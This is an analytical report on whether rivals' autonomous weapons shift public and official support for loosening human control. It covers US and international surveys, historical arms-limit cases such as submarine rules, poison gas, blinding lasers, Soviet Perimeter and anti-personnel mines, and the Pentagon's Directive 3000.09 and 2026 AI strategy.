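In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected to the design of Horowitz's survey. She argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had told people about the weapons' possible benefits but not about malfunctions or dead civilians. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he had left out a version in which they were worse because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people opposed them. He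 also pointed out that most people know little about such weapons and form their opinions partly from what officials tell them.

Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, while Horowitz's is better for testing the adversary argument, since officials will mention China and Russia whether or not pollsters do. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so his percentages may not match the country's. He was somewhat reassured that his baseline was similar to Carpenter's.

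### Adding a rival to the question

In two surveys, more Americans supported developing military AI if other countries were doing so. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey by West in which 30 per cent supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

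Hearing about a rival's weapons therefore seems to raise American support for developing them by about 15 points. This change is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error on the difference would have been about 4 points even if Gallup had put the two questions to separate groups of only 1,000 people.

The order and wording of the questions add uncertainty that is harder to quantify. Gallup appears to have asked the same people both questions, and some who had just said no may have taken the second as an invitation to reconsider. Respondents also had to assume that rival nations had the weapons, and a careful respondent might have wanted to know which nations, what the weapons did and how anyone knew about them.

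Random assignment deals with the first problem because each person sees only one version. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, used this method and also found that support rose when people learned that rivals were developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support also rose when they learned that allies were developing them, so fear of an enemy can't fully explain the effect. Some respondents may have concluded that weapons other countries want must work, or that such weapons are becoming normal.

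The same study found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This fits poorly with the adversary argument that a rival's weapons are a reason to give up on limits. Many Americans apparently want their country to keep up with rivals and negotiate limits at the same time.

An earlier survey experiment could not measure the effect of hearing about an arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the study, which randomly assigned people different arguments about a race between the United States and China. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning, so the study could compare the arguments but had no group that answered without that information.

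It also matters whether people hear the opposing arguments. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents considered arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and could find both sides convincing. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. More found the arguments in favour convincing, between 74 and 81 per cent.

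### Who changes their mind

Whether a rival's autonomous weapons change people's minds probably depends on why they object to the weapons. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable people's attitudes are depends on how strong their moral convictions are, and on whether they care about the nature of the weapon or its results. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to change her mind because China has built one that does, while someone who objects that the weapons would leave American soldiers worse off has a very good reason to. Gallup's figures fit this distinction, since about a third of respondents remained opposed when other nations had the weapons first.

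*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that people's attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended on how error-prone they believed the weapons were. A minister who points to Russia's autonomous drones may therefore win less support if the next speaker explains how often such drones hit the wrong target.

The identity of the enemy seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using the weapons did not differ significantly between people told that the opponent was a terrorist group and people told that it was an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support. The experiment varied the enemy but not the enemy's weapons, so it doesn't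 contradict the American results. It suggests that calling a rival aggressive is not enough to increase support for using autonomous weapons.

### Developing a weapon and letting it decide

People can support developing a weapon but not want it to attack without permission. Three polls from 2026 asked more directly about the use of such weapons, but didn't tell people that a rival had them.

The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) published a poll of 1,976 American adults that asked separately about researching autonomous weapons and deploying them. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 2,200 people whether such weapons should ever be allowed to decide when to "take a human life". Both polls have a margin of error of about 2 points. ARI campaigns on this issue, and its question mentions killing, which probably lowers support for the weapons.

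The third poll covered Germany, France, the United States, Canada and Britain. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) charted the results beside a report that British officials might drop the requirement for people to choose targets. The chart appears to come from an online poll of about 10,300 people by the British firm Public First for Politico. According to *Politico*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the question was whether governments should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if these were less transparent. It was probably part of a wider Politico survey about war. Politis' *Politico Poll* dates that survey's fieldwork to 6–9 February, and Haber Aktüel's *Küresel Savaş Endişesi Batı Kamuoyunda Artıyor* gives a sample of at least 2,000 in each country.

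| Survey | What people were asked to support | In favour | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% opposed |
| The same, if other nations have them first | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 53% | 32% opposed |
| ITIF, US, 2026 | Deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 49% would research but not deploy them |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, US, 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to kill | 29% | 57% disagreed |
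| Public First, Germany, 2026 | Allowing AI to make life-and-death decisions | 33% | 47% preferred people to decide |
| Public First, Britain, 2026 | Allowing AI to make life-and-death decisions | 26% | 57% preferred people to decide |

Germany's 7-point lead over Britain is larger than the sampling error, which would be about 3 points with 2,000 people in each country. Still, more Germans wanted people to decide than wanted to allow the machines.

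About half of ITIF's respondents wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. Someone with that view could tell Gallup that the United States should develop autonomous weapons if others do, and still want a human to approve every American drone strike. Gallup's 53 per cent therefore does not show majority support for loosening human control.

None of these polls measures how much a rival's weapons would change opinion on that narrower question. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three experiments with a representative American sample that come close to half of the design needed to measure this. They varied the division of work between people and machines, and measured support for using force, trust in the system and blame for the operator when civilians died. A test of the adversary argument would vary both this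 division and the rival's weapons. Some people would read that American drones need approval for each attack and others that they don't, and half of each group would also read that Russia's drones attack without approval.

### Persuasive or true

In every survey that mentions a rival's weapons, the researchers supply the premise that the rival has them. Respondents don't check whether China has fielded such a weapon, and they would probably answer much the same way if the researchers had made it up. The 15 points measure how much the premise sways people who accept it, whether it is true, false or exaggerated.

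A reader who believed the 2019 "killer robots" headline about China's Blowfish A3 had as much reason to change her mind about autonomous weapons as a reader in 2026 who learns about the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia, though the evidence for the second is far better. An experiment could test whether people notice the difference by telling one group that a rival's company advertises an autonomous weapon, a second that investigators have recovered one, and a third nothing about rivals. If support for autonomous weapons rose equally in the first two groups, officials could win people over by citing a rival's advertising alone.

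Surveys show that pointing to a rival's autonomous weapons is politically useful. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that Gallup's poll echoed the way American defence officials describe competition with China. Officials who want more freedom to automate therefore have good reason to mention the rival first. But surveys can't show whether unsupervised weapons win battles or whether Western restraint would influence Beijing or Moscow, so sceptical listeners may fairly ask for evidence.

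Soldiers and officials will write and apply the rules, so their opinions may matter more than the public's. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. That survey predates the war in Ukraine by almost a decade and did not mention a rival's weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), reasoning that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as a model's capabilities. Paul Lushenko's work for Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* concerns the public, and whether new weapons make killing more acceptable by dehumanizing the enemy.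 An experiment that told only some officers about a rival's unsupervised drones would be more useful for judging policy than another poll of voters.

### Chinese and Russian opinion

There is little comparable evidence from China. The best comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, including China, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

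Support for the six uses was generally higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. The Prague experiment also found more support for autonomous weapons in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany. These results are weak evidence for Robert Work's idea that authoritarian states are naturally drawn to automation, since Taiwan is a democracy. Chinese respondents may have given answers they thought were safe, but Beijing's official position is that people must stay in control, so caution should have lowered support for the autonomous system.

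Jungherr and colleagues also asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI more, but the relationship was weak. Moving from complete trust in Russia to none was associated with a rise in support of about 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale, averaged over all six uses. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, so general distrust of Beijing does not seem to make people accept these weapons.

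People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI but still want it because they expect other states to have it, as in a security dilemma. Alternatively, people who find AI dangerous may just think it is powerful. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

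Neither this survey nor the Prague experiment told Chinese respondents that the United States had autonomous weapons. A study that did would be worth running, because if Chinese support rose by about 15 points, Western governments that loosened their limits would make it easier for Beijing to do the same. The study would still measure only public opinion, which the PLA has no obligation to follow.

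Neither study included Russia. Survey researchers would find it even harder to get honest answers there, because Russians can go to prison for criticizing their armed forces.

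## History: when rivals have and have not observed limits on weapons

Surveys record only what people say they would do about a rival's weapons, but several times in the past century governments have had to decide whether to keep a limit that a rival might break. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared such cases from antiquity to the present to find out why some limits held.

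Scharre and Lamberth think the success of a limit on weapons depends on whether states want it and whether it can work. How much states want it depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. To work, the limit has to be clear, forces must be able to obey it in battle, and each side needs some way to see what the other is doing. It also helps if fewer states have to agree. They count a limit as successful if it restrains conduct, even if someone occasionally breaks it.

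### Submarines and merchant crews

Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn an enemy merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. On 6 November 1936 the main naval powers confirmed that submarines had to do the same, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather with land or another ship nearby. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) gives the number of parties as 53, and they included Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States.

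A submarine that obeyed the rule had to surface, which gave up its main advantage. On the surface, a merchant ship could ram it or a single gun could sink it, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Governments knew this from the First World War. German submarines had at first fired warning shots and searched ships before sinking them. But Britain had been arming merchant ships since 1913, and it told their captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had not yet attacked. Britain called the guns defensive, but they made it more dangerous for German crews to follow the law. In 1915 the United States proposed mutual restraint, which Germany accepted and Britain refused.

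The limit broke down faster in the next war. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rule. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could now radio a submarine's position to the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of ship, including those that used their radios when stopped.

The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine attacks. At 5:52 p.m. in Washington on 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". He could not yet know how Japanese submarines would treat American merchant crews. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's book on the decision, calls the order critical to the success of American submarines. According to StrategyPage's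 *Book Review*, Holwitt also refutes the common view that the navy dropped this limit only because of Pearl Harbor.

Violations of the 1936 rules against sinking merchant ships without warning were easy to detect, since survivors reached land and ships called for help by radio. Navies broke the rules anyway because such attacks were so effective. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but it did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

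### Poison gas

In 1899 several European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas, which injured or killed 6,000 French soldiers. Germany argued, correctly, that a canister is not a projectile. As this case shows, a state can get around a ban that lists a weapon's technical features by using a weapon that lacks them.

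Germany had also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported a French shell filled with poison gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think these reports may have helped push Germany into developing its own gas. If so, this is an early case of a government loosening its limits partly because of a rival's weapon that did not exist.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas, though many states declared they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it against them. The major powers all had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, and Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, their armies did not use gas against one another in Europe, even while their air forces were destroying cities.

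Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than the treaty does. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in the Holocaust, and Japan used gas against Chinese forces. Neither group of victims could respond in kind. An army that used gas against Britain or Germany could expect gas in return and would gain little, because troops with masks had survived most gas attacks in the First World War. Gas caused about 90,000 of that war's 17 million deaths. British planners thought ordinary bombs would work better than gas against German troops landing on a beach, but they planned to use gas against ports that Germany had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection.

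The threat of retaliation was also credible. Everybody would know that gas had been used, and governments kept their stocks under central control, so a junior officer was unlikely to start using it on his own. "No gas" was also a clear rule. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, pointed out that "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances.

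Limits on bombing broke down in stages during the Second World War. Britain and Germany at first avoided each other's cities but attacked ships, and Britain then bombed oil and rail targets in German towns. When German bombers hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and both sides soon abandoned their remaining restraint.

### Blinding lasers and the ZM-87

In 1995 the Chinese state arms company NORINCO offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. NORINCO advertised it as able to injure or dazzle the eyes of enemy soldiers two to three kilometres away. The United States was also developing lasers that could damage eyes. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The protocol does not cover blindness that other military lasers, such as rangefinders, cause incidentally.

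China accepted the protocol banning blinding laser weapons in November 1998, a few months after it came into force. NORINCO reportedly stopped making its ZM-87 blinding laser around 2000, after building about 22. Those figures are unconfirmed, and it is unclear what happened to the finished weapons. Still, China accepted a ban on a weapon it already had. That is better evidence of restraint than its offer to ban only autonomous weapons that combine five features, because no army wants a weapon with all five.

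China and other countries gave up fairly little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success partly to its narrow scope, because armies may still use dazzlers, which blind a person temporarily. A dazzled gunner can't aim, so armies keep most of the military benefit.

A blinding campaign would be fairly easy to notice, since eye doctors would see the injuries. A single violation is harder to prove. A laser that dazzles a pilot at three kilometres may do permanent damage at a few hundred metres, so the same device could be legal or illegal depending on what its designers intended. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring two American airmen's eyes with a laser, and China denied it. Scharre and Lamberth prefer rules about a weapon's purpose when technology is changing, because technical definitions go out of date. The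 disadvantage is that an outsider can't observe purpose.

### Perimeter: a limit the Soviet Union may have set for itself

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. No treaty limited how much of it the Soviet Union could automate. The usual description of how it works has five steps:

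1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions.
3. If the leadership appears to be dead or out of contact, a few duty officers in a deep bunker decide whether to retaliate.
4. Command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes as they fly.
5. The surviving nuclear missiles launch, even if their own crews are dead.

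The fourth and fifth steps are highly automated. People dispute the third, and whether the Soviet Union ever fielded a version in which the sensors launched the command missiles without an officer. Almost all the evidence comes from the recollections of people who worked on nuclear forces. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected many of these recollections for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

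| Witness | Position | What he recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin (1992) | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The automatic system was in place and nobody had to push a button, but it was switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov (1993) | Missile designer | He designed the automatic trigger, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser to the chief of the General Staff | The military explored automatic systems and stopped developing them as too dangerous and unreliable |
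| Valery Yarynich | Colonel in the missile forces | Duty officers would make the decision |

Surikov told Hines that the automatic trigger "was never realized", and that Akhromeev had turned it down on General Korobushin's advice. But nine months before that interview, Korobushin himself had said that the trigger existed. Either one of them was mistaken or misleading, or they meant different things by "automatic". Hines and colleagues worked from written notes in both interviews, so the exact words are harder to check.

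Other sources don't settle the matter. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, and cites two Western specialists who thought so too. The best-known source on the duty officers' role is Yarynich, who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The magazine Wired also relied on him for its well-known account of Perimeter, so the two reports depend on the same witness. It is fairly safe to say that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic version and that some senior officers opposed it, but it is uncertain whether those officers won.

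Danilevich's and Surikov's accounts count against Robert Work's hypothesis about authoritarian states. If they are right, Soviet commanders had the design and badly feared an American first strike, but still refused to automate the decision to launch. They refused without any promise from Washington, because a faulty sensor could have led to their own country's destruction. Commanders have much less to fear from a malfunctioning drone, which might hit the wrong lorry.

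Foreign governments could see almost none of this. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and took the launches for an ordinary test. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that they had been an exercise of Perimeter. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity", because a system like this deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Even in secret, it might still have been useful, because Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

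### Anti-personnel mines and the Russian threat

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or touches a wire, and no human approves the attack. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Most states joined, but China, Russia and the United States did not.

| State | Main reasons for staying outside |
|---|---|
| United States | In September 1997 it failed to get exceptions for the defence of South Korea and for anti-personnel mines used to protect anti-tank mines |
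| Russia | It wanted mines to defend long borders and important sites, and said it lacked affordable alternatives |
| China | It also cited long land borders and the right to defend itself cheaply, and preferred the CCW's looser rules on mines |

Many states near Russia joined the treaty anyway. Finland and Poland did so as late as 2012, when Russia had been outside it for 15 years. They kept their promise even though the neighbour they feared most did not do the same, which contradicts the simplest form of the adversary argument.

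Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed five NATO members' minds about the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave, citing the long-term threat from Russia.

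| State | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, doesn't allow a state to complete its withdrawal during a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia was using mines on a large scale and that the ban gave Russia an unfair advantage.

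This is the closest precedent for Western governments loosening a limit because of a rival. Their case was stronger than the one about autonomous weapons in one important way, because Russia's conduct was known. It had never accepted the ban, and deminers in Ukraine were digging up its mines. But Russia's policy on mines had hardly changed since 1997, while the chance of having to fight a Russian invasion had risen, which made a cheap weapon that slows infantry more valuable.

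The other steps of the argument were still open to dispute. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, and it decided to stay in the treaty. Estonia's defence minister said that his country had no plans at the time to acquire or use the mines, so Estonia withdrew mainly to keep the option open. Russia may not see much difference between keeping that option and acquiring the mines.

### What separates the limits that held

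Scharre and Lamberth's conditions fit these cases reasonably well, but some matter more than others.

| Case | Was the line clear? | Could forces obey it and still fight well? | Could a rival see a violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1939–1941 | Fairly | No | Yes | Failed |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Held |
| Blinding lasers, since 1995 | Mostly | Yes | Injuries yes, intent hardly | Largely held |
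| Automatic nuclear retaliation | No agreed line | Yes, if duty officers survived | No | Disputed |
| Mines, since 1997 | Yes | Easily in peace, less so against an invasion | Yes | Held for most members, but six left or suspended it |

The 1936 rule failed even though everyone could see the violations, so visibility alone was not enough to make a limit hold. The limits on gas and lasers held because an army that obeyed them lost little and, in the case of gas, also because the enemy could punish a violation. Military value was probably the most important condition, as Scharre and Lamberth say.

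Judging a weapon's usefulness afterwards is somewhat circular, since analysts may call gas ineffective because armies didn't use it and submarines indispensable because navies did. Scharre and Lamberth partly guard against this by pointing out that gas would have been useful, since the threat of it alone forces soldiers to fight in masks. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of the different conditions.

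They find that complete bans work better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and they speculate that a complete ban on submarines might have worked. This is hard to test because countries never agreed to one. Navies would have had the same military reasons to break it. A complete ban has the clearest advantage when cheating would otherwise begin with a small exception, as it did with bombing.

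Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that a limit's legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept some informal arrangements. On this view, whether any agreement from the CCW talks is binding matters less than whether it sets a limit that soldiers can recognise and obey. A treaty may still help a government resist pressure from its own generals, an effect their comparison doesn't measure.

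### Why human control is harder

A rule requiring human approval for every attack resembles the submarine rule more than the ban on gas. A submarine had to surface to obey, and a drone has to keep a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to find the pilot. In both cases, the military disadvantage of complying depends on what the enemy does and grows during the war. The resemblance is weaker for targets that someone can choose before launch, because terminal guidance preserves much of the military benefit without breaking the rule, as dazzlers did under the ban on blinding lasers.

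Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent than it was with gas. An army that stops requiring human approval can expect its enemy to do the same, but it may not mind much if it thinks its own drones are better. Gas stayed in depots until a government released it, whereas a drone crew at the front may be able to turn off the approval requirement themselves.

The greatest difference is that outsiders can recognise a gas attack or a torpedoed liner, but cannot tell from a destroyed lorry whether the drone that hit it was autonomous or piloted. Perimeter is the only one of the five cases with the same problem, and three decades of interviews have not established whether a person had to approve the launch.

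Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways around this. Inspectors could examine the software, but as Altmann and Sauer warned, it could be updated afterwards. Restricting AI chips might work for systems that need the most advanced ones, but not for Russia's drones, which use cheap ones. States could also limit features that are visible and hard to change. For example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, to prevent swarms of autonomous ones from hunting people. That rule would be as clear as "no gas", but Russia and Ukraine now depend on such drones, so it fails the test of military value.

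The fourth suggestion is to regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another country's ships. The other crew could see at once if the ship broke the rule, even without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. Navies could try this in peacetime, when a mistake about who was in control is less likely to make either side lose a battle.

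## American policy: what the documents and decisions show

Under the adversary argument, Western forces should loosen their own limits. The United States has no rule that a person must approve every attack with conventional weapons, though American officials sometimes describe its limits that way. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Officials rewrote it in 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again.

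### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires every weapon to leave the people in charge of it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Its glossary defines "operator" and "target selection" but not "appropriate". China also leaves the word undefined in its promise of "appropriate" human involvement. However, the Pentagon has published a procedure for deciding whether a weapon meets the standard and specified which officials must sign off.

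The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes both weapons that an operator can stop and weapons that nobody can, so human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop systems fall into the same category. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. A drone that uses terminal guidance against a marked vehicle is therefore semi-autonomous, while the hypothetical munition that hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres is autonomous.

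Autonomous weapons need a senior review unless the directive exempts them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it reaches the forces, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The reviewers check that people can exercise appropriate judgment, that attacks will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also check the testing and the legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

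| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | The directive exempts local defence against objects |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | It is non-lethal and works against equipment |
| Gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only objects |
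| Munition that hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres | Yes | It chooses within a category and isn't defending anything |
| Seabed mine | No | The directive doesn't apply to mines |

The munition might well pass review, since its commander has limited its area and time. The directive applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to weapons, and these call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reviewers could therefore object that nobody can switch the munition off, or they could decide that its self-destruct timer is enough. If it then passed its tests and lawyers approved it, American forces could field it.

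The directive contains no ban to lift, so loosening American limits would mean narrower changes, such as exempting more weapons from the review, letting more junior officials approve them or cutting the tests.

### Why there is no human in the loop

Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he explains that the directive intentionally omits the phrase "human in the loop." It requires a person to make an informed decision before the use of force and to be accountable for it.

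He gives four examples, in rising order of difficulty:

1. **A ship's gun.** The Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980, normally fires under human control. If more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic. A commander has authorised its use, and the operator has chosen the mode.
2. **A smarter air-to-air missile.** It works much like the AMRAAM but finds its target with image-recognition software, in a place where jamming has cut communications. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but a person has decided to fire it, as with existing missiles.
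3. **A drone aircraft that hunts bombers.** The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany its fighters, with a pilot overseeing the use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends to find and shoot down enemy bombers without further approval.
4. **An autonomous tank.** The ground is full of things a tank might mistake for a target, so he expects people to oversee it closely unless AI improves a great deal.

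Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them.

Horowitz thinks misunderstanding of the directive has held American forces back. Many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, and some developers have hesitated because of restrictions that don't exist. He considers greater autonomy increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. China is the obvious opponent in such a war, but his argument depends on its ability to jam communications and would be just as strong if China kept humans in control of its own weapons.

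Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which took part in the same review, warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development. Horowitz would partly agree, since he wants the directive to give developers confidence. The campaigners also complained of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service said in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official would not tell campaigners in January 2023 whether any had. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review stops bad weapons or discourages people from proposing any.

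The two sides disagree mainly about whether a decision before launch is enough. That depends on how much the commander can know about what the weapon will meet. Suppose the munition's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for an armoured one. If two civilian vehicles a minute drive through its area, it will examine 120 in an hour, with about a 70 per cent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), provided the errors are independent and no real target turns up first. For a missile seeker with the same software that examines only three vehicles, the chance is 3 per cent. The commander exercised judgment in both cases, but that judgment was a much better safeguard in the second. The directive requires the time and area to match the commander's intentions but caps neither, so much depends on the reviewers.

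Horowitz's reading also limits what American officials can say about rivals. If a commander who authorises a mission and answers for it has exercised human judgment, then so has the Chinese officer in PLA Daily who keeps the "final decision" and launches a swarm. Russia could say the same of its autonomous Molniya drones, because a person chose the petrol station. An American official who accepts this standard for American weapons can still accuse Russia of poor testing or indifference to civilians, but can't consistently say that Russia has abandoned human control merely because its drones pick their own targets within an area.

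### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Officials kept the central standard when they replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and changed much of what surrounds it.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
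| Exempt automatic defences | Crewed bases and platforms | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well |
| AI | No separate rules | The Pentagon's ethical principles apply |
| Urgent waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No stated exception |
| Guidance for developers | Criteria only | Criteria, a flowchart and a working group |

The rule on lost contact is the most interesting omission from the 2023 text, since jamming is the best argument for loosening control over attacks. The 2012 rule prohibited a drone from selecting new targets after losing its radio link. The 2023 text has no such explicit prohibition, but it counts the drone as autonomous if its designers intended that behaviour, so the drone needs the senior review. The practical difference may be small, because the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories.

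The change to the waiver also matters less than it first appears, because another part of the 2023 directive, which the waiver doesn't mention, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

The new version grew from 15 pages to 24. Experts and campaigners told Breaking Defense at the time that it made the policy clearer but added no major new limits on development. The text supports their assessment, which shows that an update can clarify the policy without loosening or tightening it.

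The official explanation for updating the directive on autonomy in weapons systems had little to do with rivals. The Pentagon cited changes in technology, its own organisation and the security environment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). Edwards (2023) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who wanted the United States to remain the leader in developing new systems and in safety. Horowitz adds that directives come up for review every ten years and that the war in Ukraine had shown how electronic warfare affects remotely piloted drones. The "security environment" surely included China and Russia, but none of these explanations depends on either country removing human control from its AI weapons.

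### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. The memorandum, Department of War (2026), uses the administration's new name for the department. It begins with Trump's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI and describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces must build on their "lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI.

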